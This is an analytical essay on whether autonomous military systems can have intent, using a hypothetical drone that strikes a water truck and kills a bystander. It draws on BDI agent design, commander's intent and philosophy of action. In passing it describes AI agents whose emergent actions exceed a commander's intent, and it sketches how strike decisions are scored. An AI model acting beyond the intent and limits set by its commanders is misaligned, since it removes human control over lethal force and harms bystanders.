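# Attributing intent and understanding to autonomous military systems

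## What does it mean to say that a military machine has intent?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. People who build and use such weapons, or the unarmed robots and software around them, often say that a machine wants something, knows something or belongs to the team, as they would of a person. Kott and Stump (2019), in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, give an unusually full example of this language. Both were at the US Army Research Laboratory, though they speak for themselves and not the Army. They forecast a battlefield crowded with networked "things", including ground sensors, missiles, drones, troop carriers, robots the size of insects, and "cyber robots" that exist only as software. They expect soldiers to face a world "where things have a mind of their own" and act in ways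 that may look inexplicable.

That sentence is mostly about the soldiers, who will be unable to predict the machines around them and will have no direct control, or control only over whether to take a specific destructive action. None of this requires the machines to have minds, since even dice are unpredictable. The separate claims about what the machines must do are demanding. The machines must reason about an enemy who is trying to deceive them, infer what friends, enemies and civilians intend, and allow for "the social, cognitive and physical needs of their human teammates". They must become "team-mates—not tools". Kott and Stump concede that all this lay far beyond the AI of their day. They also expect humans and machines to stay "largely opaque to each other", which would be unusual for a team.

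The one large exception in Kott and Stump's picture is munitions, which "will not be autonomous". They assume that the combatants will comply with a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, but add that nobody can predict what other countries will decide.

### A drone on a road

The example used from here on does not make that assumption. A commander sends an armed drone to a stretch of road for two hours, with orders to stop ammunition trucks. The drone loses its radio link, so nobody can view its camera feed or call it off. It strikes a truck that was carrying water, and the blast kills a bystander.

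The case is invented, but military planners routinely allow for a lost link. Kott and Stump describe a software agent for cyber defence that has to plan and act mostly alone, because jamming will often cut it off from its human controller.

Hitting the truck was a mistake of fact, because the drone hit the object it had selected but had misidentified that object. The bystander's death was a side effect, because the strike would have stopped the truck just as well if she had been a mile away. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) separates direct intent from oblique intent, which roughly covers side effects that someone anticipates but does not aim at. Whether her death was obliquely intended therefore depends on whether anyone, or anything, anticipated it.

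### Existence, intent, relationships, understanding

In March 2015 Jon Bornstein, who led the group that coordinates autonomy research across the US Department of Defense, briefed an industry conference on its plans. In *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, Bornstein (2015) describes perception, reasoning and intelligence as giving an entity "existence, intent, relationships, and understanding" in the battle space with respect to some mission. Bornstein offers this as a one-sentence summary of a research area and does not define the terms. The list is still useful because each term adds something different to the claim that a machine works automatically.

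That claim needs a definition first. In *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy*, Grabowski and Rajkowski (2013) surveyed US government documents on the subject for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. They quote a 2011 Pentagon roadmap that describes automatic systems as "fully preprogrammed". Such a system can hold a speed or adjust a rudder to stay on a GPS track. It can correct deviations from a plan but cannot define the plan. An automatic version of the road drone would fly to a fixed point and fire at a fixed time, whatever was there.

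"Existence" makes sense here if it means being a lasting participant that both sides must account for in their plans. The ordinary sense is too broad to be useful, since a parked lorry also exists. Grabowski and Rajkowski show that once an "independent entity" enters the force, people must ask where it fits in the command structure, who can command it, and whether it can give commands itself. These questions don't arise for a rifle. But existence in this sense gives the machine a role without implying a mental life, since a minefield also persists and both armies plan around it.

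An intention is a commitment to bring something about, which guides planning and action. A drone with something like an intention would adjust to events, searching for another truck if the first turned off and changing position if smoke covered the road. But military writers mostly use "intent" for something that a human has and passes on. Commander's intent is the purpose and desired end state of an operation, stated so that subordinates can adapt when plans fail. An Army engineer quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Under Pentagon's Plans, There's An 'AI' in Team* wanted robots to carry out a set of behaviours "based on the commander's intent, with as little guidance as possible". In *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box*, a web page by the manufacturer BAE Systems, an operator defines the "mission intent" for a team of drones. So "the machine has intent" may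 mean only that it carries someone else's intent, as a written order does. The term is useful only if what the machine carries guides what it does.

Kott and Stump use "relationships" to mean more than data links. They include a variety of relations that change during a mission, from tightly controlling some systems to leaving others alone. Grabowski and Rajkowski quote a 2012 Pentagon research programme that foresaw machines in a "peer-to-peer relationship with the warfighter". A person can control a tool, but a peer relationship requires both sides to adjust, each keeping track of what the other is doing and needs. The drone on the road has lost even its data link, so its only remaining relation to the commander is the order it left with.

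"Understanding" is the most demanding of the four words. Bornstein's slides set the goal of a shared understanding of the battle space that includes the mission, background knowledge, intent and sensor data. A drone could match the outline of a military truck without understanding why ammunition matters, or what a truck full of water would mean to the people waiting for it. According to the 2011 roadmap, as quoted by Grabowski and Rajkowski, machines "lack the human ability to step outside a problem" and rethink it in light of the commander's intent. Bornstein's near-term list was modest, with the automation of low-level behaviours and object classification at less than real-time speed. "System self-awareness" was on the far-term list, so in 2015 the four words still described an ambition.

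### Autonomy as a task and autonomy as self-government

The word "autonomous" is open to the same overreading. In *Secret Agent Man*, published in War on the Rocks, Adam Elkus identifies at least four meanings. A program may be called autonomous because it reasons about alternatives, because it can act at all without human intervention, because it manages its interactions with the world so as to stay alive (the biological sense), or because it runs and executes decisions with nobody intervening. He complains that, read loosely enough, the term covers everything from a thermostat to an advanced mobile robot. Kott and Stump unintentionally support his point when they use an unattended ground sensor as their example of "complete autonomy", since a sensor that runs unsupervised does not necessarily govern itself.

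The two most relevant senses of autonomy here are delegation and self-government. In the first, a person with authority hands over a decision, within limits. In the second, an agent chooses its own ends, which is roughly what philosophers mean when they call an adult autonomous. The road drone has only the first kind. It selects which truck to strike, but it did not choose to be at war or to treat ammunition as important, and it cannot decide halfway through its two hours that the road is not worth the time.

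Official American definitions of autonomy tend to start from delegation, but a later one also requires understanding. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the hunt for a definition a waste of time and money, and settled for saying that "a capability that is delegated to the machine is considered autonomous". Bornstein's briefing, which draws on the same report, puts "self-governing" in quotation marks, limits it to "specified boundaries", and remarks that neither soldier nor machine is truly autonomous. The definition in the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), quoted in C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016), starts from "delegation of a decision to an authorized entity to take action within specific boundaries". It then requires the system to compose and select its own courses of action from "its knowledge and understanding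 of the world, itself, and the situation". Delegation is an arrangement between people and a machine that anyone can check by reading the orders, but it is much harder to check whether the machine has the required knowledge and understanding, because those are internal to it.

Delegation also leaves the chain of command unchanged. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* divides command into authority, responsibility and decision-making, and holds that autonomy lets a commander "delegate control to a machine while maintaining command". This describes how command ought to work. It is harder to apply in the case of the lost link, because for two hours the commander is responsible for the machine but cannot control it.

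### Intention and intentionality

Intentionality and intention are also easy to confuse because the words look alike. In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something. Intentions have it, since an intention is about the thing intended, but most things that have intentionality are not intentions. Beliefs have it, and so does a map of a road, which is about the road even though the map has no intentions.

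"Intentional" is the adjective for both "intention" and "intentionality", and writers on AI do not keep the two nouns distinct. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) defines intentionality as a profile of behaviour marked by purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. In the terms used here, that mostly describes intention.

The distinction helps explain the harms on the road. Suppose the drone's software labelled the water truck "ammunition truck". The label was wrong, but the plan to stop ammunition trucks contained no error. The first harm was therefore a failure of representation, and there may have been no bad intention behind it. The bystander raises a different problem, because the software may not have represented her at all.

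### Three readings of one sentence

Suppose that an operator, looking at the wreck afterwards, remarks that "the drone wanted the truck". The operator could mean three things.

A figurative attribution uses a mental word as shorthand and makes no claim about how the machine works. An operator might say that the drone "went for" the truck in the way people say that water "wants" to run downhill, and no inspection of the software could prove the operator wrong. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, gives a reason to treat talk of a machine's intention as only figurative. He argues that in machine learning, a goal is what the system's objective function encodes, while an intention is the human act of choosing that goal and standing behind it. On this account, the drone has a goal, but only people have intentions.

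A functional attribution is the stronger claim that some state of the machine does the job that a want or an intention does in a person. This claim would be false of a crude drone that fires at the first warm object to cross a line, even though on video its strike could look exactly like that of a drone that had picked out a truck, followed it behind a barn and waited at the far side. A tester could tell the two apart only by changing the circumstances. To want the truck, in this functional sense, a machine needs a state that ranks the truck above other things. To intend to destroy it, the machine must also settle on doing so and organise its next moves accordingly. Chiappetta and Mahari use functional attributions and disclaim any attribution of consciousness. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) does the same, on the ground that much of the theory of intention fits any planning agent that has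 goals and limited resources.

Read literally, "the drone wanted the truck" means that the drone wanted it in the full sense in which a person wants things. People disagree about what that sense includes. George Lucas argues in *Introduction* that a machine without consciousness and self-consciousness cannot deliberate or act with intent, so an unsupervised "targeting decision" by a machine is formally impossible. His argument is about what a decision is, so a more capable drone would not be evidence against it. It depends on the premise that deliberation and intent require consciousness. Someone who thinks that wanting, even in people, consists in having a state that plays a certain role will reject that premise and see little difference between the functional and literal readings.

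Much military language is easier to judge once it is clear how the words are meant. "A mind of their own" is a figure of speech that expresses surprise. Bornstein's four words are most charitably read as functional, as a list of jobs that engineers hoped some part of a machine would one day do. Neither source supports a literal reading.

Whether we read the machine's "wanting" literally or figuratively also affects where we look for whoever must answer for the water truck and the bystander. If it is figurative, we look directly to the people involved: the commander who set the task, the developers who chose what the software would seek, and the officials who fielded it. Hilbert would trace each contributor's choices and grade responsibility by how specific the intent was and how foreseeable the harm. On his account, people can be responsible without having intended this strike on this truck,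 if their deliberate choices made that category of error a foreseeable risk.

If the drone wanted something in the functional sense, its logs and design also become evidence. They might show what goal the system was pursuing, whether it registered the bystander, and whether that goal had drifted from the order. The people who built and tested that part of the machine then come under scrutiny. Chiappetta and Mahari are less confident than Hilbert that responsibility will be traced to a person. As systems pursue goals over longer chains of action, they argue, harm can come from steps that no single human specified or foresaw, and responsibility may dissipate among developers, deployers and users. They propose more human oversight as a system's functional profile strengthens, and they name autonomous weapons among the high-risk cases.

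The drone itself is a candidate for blame only if we read "intent" literally. The commander's position is then more like that of an officer whose soldier fired at the wrong truck. But literally wanting something would not be enough to make the drone blameworthy, since most people would say that a dog literally wants its bone, and nobody holds the dog legally responsible for taking it.

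## What do engineers build when they give a machine intent?

Engineers have written programs with a part named "intentions" since the 1980s. The usual design, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, keeps separate records of what the program takes to be true, what it should achieve, and what it is currently committed to doing. *BDI Agent Architectures*, a survey of the field, describes the model as the basis for much of the research on autonomous agents over thirty years and traces it to the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 work on intention. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, explain why someone would build a machine this way, using the main example of air traffic control, where conditions keep changing and nobody can wait for perfect information.

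### Why a program needs somewhere to keep its intentions

When a computer works out the landing order for aircraft, the wind can change before it finishes, and its sensors cover only some places at some times. The system therefore needs a store of information about the likely state of the world, which it updates after each reading. Rao and Georgeff call this store the system's beliefs. The system also needs information about its objectives and their priorities, which they call its desires. Desires can conflict. For example, landing each aircraft on time may be incompatible with getting the most traffic through the runway.

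A system needs more than beliefs and desires because the world can change while it calculates what to do, so its designer has to decide how often it should reconsider. A system that followed decision theory would recalculate the best action whenever anything changed, but the world might change again before it finished. A conventional program runs its chosen procedure to the end, even if the procedure has become pointless. Rao and Georgeff compromise by storing the chosen course of action, which they call an intention, and limiting how often the system reconsiders it.

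They also give a formal version, which starts from an ordinary decision tree. Suppose the drone on the road has a blurred image of a truck, and its software puts the probability that the truck carries ammunition at *p*. The designers have scored a strike on an ammunition truck at 10 and a strike on a water truck at −20. Flying closer for a better look scores only 6 if the truck carries ammunition, because it might get away, and 0 if it carries water. The expected value of striking is 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), and the expected value of looking is 6*p*. Striking has the higher expected value when *p* is above about 0.83.

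Rao and Georgeff split such a tree into possible worlds, here one with an ammunition truck and one with a water truck. The probabilities of the worlds represent the agent's beliefs, and the payoffs on the paths through them represent its desires. Its intentions are the paths that remain after deleting all but the best. If *p* is 0.9, "strike" remains even in the water-truck world, because the drone has to choose before it knows which world it is in. The result also depends heavily on the score the designers gave a mistaken strike. If they had chosen −5, the drone would fire whenever *p* was above about 0.56.

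### The loop, with the road drone inside it

A BDI program runs the same short cycle over and over. For the drone, one pass might go like this:

1. The drone senses something. Its camera picks up a vehicle heading north, and the software adds this event to a queue.
2. The software updates its beliefs. The image classifier returns "ammunition truck", so the software records that an ammunition truck is on the road.
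3. The new belief generates options by triggering plans from a library that people wrote in advance. Each plan lists the event that triggers it and the conditions that must hold before it can run. "Follow" and "strike" both qualify.
4. The software filters out options that clash with its existing commitments. If the drone were already pursuing a truck to the south, "follow this one north" would fail here.
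5. The software adopts a plan. "Strike at the bend" goes into the store of intentions, along with smaller plans for tracking the truck and lining up the shot.
6. The drone acts. The next step may only be a turn to the north, after which the software collects any new events.
7. The software drops commitments that are finished or hopeless. It deletes the intention as achieved if the truck is burning, or as impossible if the truck has reached a tunnel.

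The order differs slightly from Rao and Georgeff's published loop, in which compatibility rules do the filtering whenever the program updates its records.

In the case of the water truck, the error entered at step 2. From step 3 onwards, the loop worked as designed and responded sensibly to a false belief. Rao and Georgeff's practical version of the system makes this kind of error harder to catch. To keep the program fast enough to act in real time, they allow only simple statements about the present, with no "or" and no "if". Such a program can record that the truck carries ammunition, but not that it carries either ammunition or water. A programmer could add a separate entry for "cargo uncertain", but would have to anticipate the need for it.

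### When to give up

Engineers who give a drone intentions must decide how firmly it holds to them. Rao and Georgeff describe several options. A blindly committed agent rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with its existing commitments. A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and drops a commitment if they undermine it. An open-minded agent will also drop a commitment if its desires change. Rao and Georgeff leave the choice to the user and don't claim that any of these is correct.

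Suppose the camera gets a clear view of a water tank ten seconds before the drone fires. A blindly committed drone would fire anyway, while a single-minded drone would give up the attack if its software corrected the label. The open-minded setting matters most when a commander changes the order. The road drone has lost its link, so no new order can reach it, and for those two hours an open-minded drone would behave much like a single-minded one.

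Rao and Georgeff's air traffic system, OASIS, used the single-minded setting for the agent that put arriving aircraft in order. That agent kept its sequence until all the aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. It did not recalculate when the wind shifted if every aircraft could still meet its landing time. OASIS ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, and it was being tested at Sydney airport with live radar data when Rao and Georgeff wrote.

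Suppose that the drone's beliefs did include the bystander and the prediction that a strike would kill her. Whether the drone then desires her death depends on which of Rao and Georgeff's logics for BDI agents the engineer picks. In a logic with the property they call "realism", an agent desires whatever it believes, and also desires anything that follows from its other desires. An agent that desires the strike and believes that the strike will kill her must therefore desire her death. Other logics in the family block this inference. The answer can therefore differ for the same drone with the same forecast, which is a reason not to draw moral conclusions directly from an engineer's formalism.

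### Simulated pilots

Armed forces have used these designs to populate simulations. Rao and Georgeff report that one BDI system modelled pilots in air combat. When its developers replaced rules written in the programming language FORTRAN with BDI plans, the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day. That is a good practical reason to keep goals and plans in a form that people can edit, whether or not the simulated pilots had minds.

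*Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) describes an American counterpart, TacAir-Soar, as a rule-based system able to fly most of the US military's fixed-wing missions. The system used Soar, an architecture that imitates features of human thinking such as short-term memory. The simulated pilots carried out a hierarchy of goals and plans, tracked the situation around them, coordinated with people and other simulated forces, and could take new orders in flight. In 1997 TacAir-Soar flew every US fixed-wing aircraft in Synthetic Theater of War, a continuous 48-hour training exercise.

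Jones and colleagues claim novelty mainly for the system's "scale and integration", and two days of continuous flying is decent evidence of both, but weaker evidence of what a real aircraft could do. The system was meant to generate "believable humanlike behavior", which is the right aim for a training exercise, since trainees need opponents who act like pilots. But simulated pilots can be given accurate facts about the identity and position of other aircraft. The drone on the road had to work out for itself, from a pattern of pixels, whether it was seeing an "ammunition truck", and it got this wrong.

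### Does the label prove anything?

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized his own field in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He observed that programmers liked to name parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL, and then treat the name as evidence that the program understood something or had a goal. He proposed giving the part a meaningless name, such as G0034, and seeing whether anyone still found the claim convincing.

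BDI is an obvious target for critics of mental labels, since its full name, belief-desire-intention, contains three of them. The best reply is that a label is justified when the part does the job the label describes. Rao and Georgeff first show that a system under time pressure needs to remember the course of action it last chose, and only then call that memory "intentions". Their argument would still work if the memory were called G0034. If an engineer deleted it, a drone might swing back and forth between two trucks, recalculating each time one of them moved.

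This reply supports only a functional attribution, so it won't persuade someone who, like Lucas, thinks that intent requires consciousness. It also supports some labels better than others. The entry "ammunition truck" guides the drone's behavior much as a belief would, but the software may contain nothing that connects ammunition with guns, or guns with people. McDermott's warning about UNDERSTAND still applies to that label.

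### Goals with no labelled home

The presence or absence of a component labeled "intention" doesn't prove whether a machine has an intention. Two common designs have no such component.

One option is to train a policy by reward. A policy is a function that takes in observations and returns an action. Designers write a formula that scores outcomes, perhaps +10 for stopping an ammunition truck and −20 for hitting anything else, then run the policy through many simulated missions, adjusting its internal numbers to raise its expected score. The formula states the goal, but the finished policy doesn't use the formula, so the designers could delete it before launch and the drone would fly exactly as before. The drone carries a very large set of numbers that training shaped to suit the goal, and nobody can point to the one that means "ammunition". Changing the goal requires training again, unless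 the designers made it one of the policy's inputs.

*Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, identifies a further problem with the simplest form of this method. It classes single-agent reinforcement learning (training by reward with one decision-maker) as a kind of optimal control, which treats everything the machine did not cause as chance. Suppose the enemy notices what the drone fires at and starts moving ammunition in water trucks. A policy trained on traffic that ignored the drone would treat this deception as a chance change in how trucks look. Training several agents together can address this, though the article argues that most current AI is still unsuitable for a battlefield with commanders, teammates and enemies.

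The other design is a language-model agent. A program sends a text-generating model the goal, a record of events so far and a list of available actions. The program then carries out whatever action the model writes and adds the result to the record. Unlike the goal of a reward-trained policy, this goal is stored as a sentence that an officer can read and edit. However, the sentence affects the agent's actions only through the model's internal numbers, which are as hard to read as the policy's. The model may also write out a plan, which might guide its later actions as an intention would, or might have little influence on them. An engineer could find out by editing the plan and seeing whether the actions change.

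Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, object to importing commercial agents of this kind into military command. Their essay, written at the US National Defense University, is an opinion piece and reports no tests. They worry that emergent behaviour, meaning actions nobody programmed or anticipated, can exceed the commander's intent, and they call this "insubordination by algorithm". The phrase works as a figure of speech but not literally, because a soldier is insubordinate when he understands an order and defies it, and an agent that merely misread its order would have done neither. They also point out that a log of which data led to an action does not explain whether the action was right.

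Demanding predictability is in tension with the purpose of commander's intent. Commanders state their intent so that subordinates can take sensible actions that nobody anticipated. A machine that does only what its programmers expected would meet the demand for predictability, but it would be useless when the plan fails.

### Passing on a commander's intent

In *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, Holder (2017), then at the US Army Research Laboratory, tried to work out what it would take for a robot to receive intent from a soldier. His working definition of intent is what the human wants the robot to do, plus, in some circumstances, the robot's ability to infer the human's purpose and choose behaviour that fits it. The resulting scale has seven types of intent, ordered mainly by how much the robot must interpret and how much it must know without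 being told.

| Type | What the robot must handle | A version for the road |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic commands | An explicit instruction, with some choice of path | "Fly to the bridge and watch" |
| 2. Ambiguous references | Words such as "behind" or "over there" | "Watch the track behind the barn" |
| 3. Performance conditions | Abstract conditions on how to act | "Get there without being seen" |
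| 4. Determine tasking | A goal that it must turn into specific actions | "Check the road before we leave" |
| 5. Adaptation | A change in the situation that alters the task | Leaves the road to find a wounded soldier |
| 6. Several humans | Requests that may conflict | Two officers want it in different places |
| 7. No consistent human input | A desired end state, from which it picks its own tasks | "Keep ammunition off this road", with no link |

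In the first three types, a person still tells the robot exactly what to do, but the robot has some freedom in how to do it. From type 4 onwards, it must reason about goals, and the stored knowledge it needs grows quickly. To adapt to a changing mission, for example, it needs a ranking of tasks by priority and descriptions of the mission's phases, the signs that a phase has ended, and the end state. Holder warns that the order is not strict and that a lower type could be harder to build in practice than a higher one.

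The road drone, cut off for two hours with a general task, is close to type 7, the top of the Army researchers' scale. But a type 7 robot does less than the drone, because Holder assumes that autonomous agents will not have authority to use lethal force. If they did, he writes, the robot would also have to weigh each target's priority, the potential for collateral damage, whether to capture or kill, and the effect on local people.

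People aren't especially good at following intent either. Holder summarises a field experiment, published by Shattuck in 2000, in which battalion commanders wrote orders with a statement of intent and company commanders based their own orders on them. Shattuck then introduced surprises. In one, the company could no longer complete its assigned mission but could still serve the larger purpose. In another, it finished early and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in 17 of 32 cases, but 6 of those were poor matches, which leaves 11, or about a third of the total. Having worked together for longer made no significant difference, and some pairs disagreed about what "delay" meant.

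A machine that matched its commander's intent half the time would thus be comparable to human subordinates, though many copies of it could repeat the same misreading. Holder also describes a more encouraging experiment by Winner and colleagues in 2007. Statements of the commander's priorities, such as how to trade risk against cost, led to better shared understanding and more adaptability than statements that favoured a specific course of action. Priorities are also easier to give to a machine, because software can store them as weights.

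A Pentagon research project called IMPACT let operators pass some of their intent to software in a simulated defence of a coastal base. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) describes how the operator picks a general type of mission, known as a "play", and sets priorities for timeliness, sensors and weapons. The software then generates plans to fit those priorities. If a ground robot falls behind on its way to watch a bridge, the operator can raise the weight on timeliness and get a revised plan, or propose sending a drone instead. The software can optimise only for the priorities it has settings for, so a commander who cares about bystanders but has no setting for them has not passed on that part of the intent.

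### Showing the machine's plans to an operator

Operators also need information from the machine. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, quoted in *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), required interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and that give "traceable feedback on system status". Researchers at the Army Research Laboratory proposed a more specific standard, the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model. Under this model, a display should show the machine's actions and plans (level 1), its reasoning (level 2), and the outcomes it predicts and how likely they are (level 3).

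For the road drone, level 1 might read "following vehicle, will fire at the bend". Level 2 would add that the vehicle's outline matches an ammunition truck and that such trucks have top priority. Level 3 might show a 90 per cent chance of stopping the vehicle and one person inside the blast area. The attack would look competent to an operator who saw only level 1. The operator would need level 2 to notice that the drone identified the vehicle by its outline, and level 3 to notice that someone is nearby.

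Intent displays put this into practice. IMPACT's display showed how well each proposed plan met the operator's priorities. Another, for a small simulated robot accompanying an infantry squad, used a few icons to show the robot's route, its main reason for choosing that route, and its uncertainty, because a soldier under fire only has time to glance.

Mercado and colleagues tested in 2016 whether this information helps operators make better decisions, using a simplified version of IMPACT. The 2017 report by Barnes and colleagues summarises the experiment. Participants worked through 24 scenarios, eight with level 1 alone, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three. In each scenario the software offered two plans and recommended plan A. Alerts during the task supported plan A in 63 per cent of scenarios and plan B in the rest, so an operator who always accepted the recommendation would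 have been wrong in 37 per cent of them.

Performance improved with each added level. At the two higher levels, participants were less likely to accept bad advice or reject good advice. They reported more trust with all three levels, and the extra information did not slow them down or increase their workload. The summary doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the gains, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its importance.

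Stowers and colleagues later separated information about uncertainty from the other predictions. They found that it helped people choose correctly, especially when they needed to reject the software's preferred plan, but did not significantly raise their trust. That seems healthy, since showing people that advice is weak shouldn't necessarily make them trust the software more. In studies of the squad robot, adding information about uncertainty brought no clear benefit. The 2019 report by Barnes and colleagues also notes that the trials were separate, static decisions. None of them tested how operators decide when each choice changes the situation for the next, as a drone pilot's choices do.

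A display's reliability also depends on how it is connected to the mechanism that chooses the machine's actions. In a BDI drone, the level 1 panel can directly show the stored intentions that drive the next action. A reward-trained policy stores no intentions, so engineers must add a separate layer to interpret the policy for the operator, and that layer can be wrong about why the policy acts as it does. McDermott's test applies to displays as well as code. A panel marked INTENT is informative only if a change in what it shows goes with a change in what the machine will do. On the road, the operator could not have seen the panel once the link failed, but the drone could still have logged the same information for investigators.

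## Could a machine have intentions of its own?

A BDI drone stores a commitment and acts on it. Whether that commitment is an intention depends on what intentions are, and philosophers have not agreed on this even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) starts with three forms of intention. Someone can intend to do a thing next week, do one thing with the intention of doing another, or do something intentionally. A theory should explain what these have in common. The drone on the road appears to supply an example of each. It waits for an hour, ready to stop any ammunition truck that comes. It turns north with the aim of striking at the bend. It fires on purpose rather than because of a malfunction.

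### Answering "why?"

Elizabeth Anscombe argued in her 1957 book *Intention* that people act intentionally when the question "Why?" applies to what they are doing, in the sense that asks for a reason and not just a cause. To answer, they must know what they are doing, and they know it without observing themselves. For example, a man on his way to buy milk knows where he is going without having to observe his route.

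*Intention* (Thompson, 1998), an encyclopedia article on Anscombe's book of the same name, retells her best-known example. A shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows and writes down what goes in. The two lists may match word for word, but if a list differs from what is in the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket.

The BDI version of the drone has records of both kinds. "Ammunition truck on the road" is like the detective's list because it should match the truck, though on the day it did not. "Strike at the bend" is like the shopper's list because the drone's actions should match it. If an investigator asks why the drone turned north, the software can return the entry that was steering it ("to strike at the bend"), then the entry above that ("to stop ammunition"). Thompson notes that such answers reverse the order in which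 an agent reasons from ends to means, so a program that files each plan under the goal it serves can produce them by reading upwards. The separate layer that interprets a reward-trained drone is like the detective because it describes what the drone does without steering it.

So the BDI drone has roughly the right structure, but Anscombe requires knowledge, and it is not obvious that looking up an entry counts as knowing anything. Some of her followers also deny that an intention is a state stored inside the agent. They hold that anyone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it, however little has happened so far. If they are right, an engineer who searches the drone's memory for its intention is looking for the wrong kind of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the problem that someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route, but has taken a wrong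 turn, is not on the way to doing that. The drone made the same sort of mistake. Hitting a water truck was never going to stop any ammunition, so it is hard to explain the drone's turn north without mentioning a state whose content was stopping ammunition.

### A belief and a desire

In 1963 the American philosopher Donald Davidson proposed that an action is intentional because of its relation to a "primary reason", which consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that the action is of that kind. The pair both causes the action and shows what appealed to the agent about it. The drone's designers assigned a high score to stopping ammunition trucks, and its classifier identified a vehicle as one. The score and the classification together caused the drone to fire, and they also make sense of its firing.

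Davidson also held that an action is something an agent does that was "intentional under some description", as another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. This account handles the mistake of fact well. The drone intentionally struck the vehicle at the bend but did not intentionally destroy a water truck, although a single explosion did both. The same would be true of a human gunner. The account requires beliefs and desires, though not consciousness, and whether the drone has beliefs and desires is disputed.

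Davidson saw that having the right cause is not enough to make an action intentional. Suppose someone plans to shake as a signal to a confederate, and the plan makes him so nervous that he shakes. His intention caused the shaking, but he did not shake intentionally. Similarly, suppose the drone's decision to strike makes its processor run hot, and the heat shorts the circuit that releases the missile. The decision caused the launch and the missile hit the truck as planned, yet an investigator would report a malfunction. Philosophers still disagree about how to describe the right kind of causal path, and whether it can be described at all. A machine at least has a design document that shows the intended path, but relying on it makes the drone's intention depend on what its designers intended.

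The 1963 theory also could not account for the hour of waiting, when the drone has a goal but has taken no step towards hitting any particular truck. Davidson later allowed for intentions of this kind and identified them with an all-out judgement that an action is desirable. This looks a lot like what the drone's software does when it finds the option with the highest expected score. Bratman objected that people can choose when they know that neither option is best. If two identical trucks come up the road, their scores tie, and a judgement of which is more desirable cannot settle the choice. A one-line rule could make the drone pick the left-hand truck, but the drone also has to keep to that choice.

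### Settling on a plan

Bratman's own account, from which engineers took the BDI design, centres on keeping to the choice. An intention settles what to do and resists reconsideration. It also constrains later planning, because the agent now has to find means to its end and reject options that conflict with it. Bratman justifies planning this way on practical grounds, since it lets agents decide while they still have time to think and lets them coordinate with other people and with their own future selves. The account doesn't mention consciousness, and a drone with a slow processor also needs to decide in advance. Of the three accounts, this is the easiest for a machine to satisfy. *Towards Responsible AI* bases its definition of machine intention on Bratman but leaves out beliefs and states of mind, which it concedes are the subject of much of the philosophical debate.

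The account also gives us a way to tell whether the drone intended the bystander's death. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) follows Bratman in listing what intentions do. An intention makes the agent work out how to achieve it, limits which other intentions the agent can adopt, and leads the agent to track whether it has succeeded. The paper adds that an agent need not intend every side effect it expects. Suppose the drone did predict the woman's death. We can ask whether it looked for ways to cause her death, whether it would have rejected a plan because she would survive it, and whether it would have fired again if she had survived. If the answer to all three is no, the drone did not intend her death, even if it was certain that she would die.

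That may not settle whether it killed her intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts a case of Anscombe's in which a man is paid to pump water into a house and carries on after he learns that the water is poisoned. He does not intend to harm the people inside, who are not part of his plan, but he poisons them intentionally. A drone would resemble him if it forecast the woman's death and fired anyway, but not if its software never represented her.

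Bratman's account has two drawbacks here. First, an agent that resists reconsidering its intentions can be slow to notice that the moral reasons have changed, which is a worse fault in a drone than in most other agents that plan. Second, some purposeful behaviour involves no plan. Bratman allows that there may be intentional action without intention, and a reward-trained drone that responds to each image separately might be an example.

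### If the prediction works

A sceptic can grant that the drone stores a commitment but deny that it intends anything, because "commitment" is just a convenient name for a line of data. Daniel Dennett replies that intending requires nothing more. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we work from its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its makers built it to do, as we do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. An enemy driver who knows nothing about the drone's code can still predict in this way that it will wait where the road leaves the trees. Dennett claims that if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions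 of a system's behaviour, that system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had taken a similar view. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) argues that ascribing beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, "if done conservatively", and sometimes necessary to express what we know about its state. His standard example was a thermostat. In a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), the philosopher John Searle recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy answered that it had three: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold, and that it was fine. Searle told the story as an example of exaggerated claims about computers.

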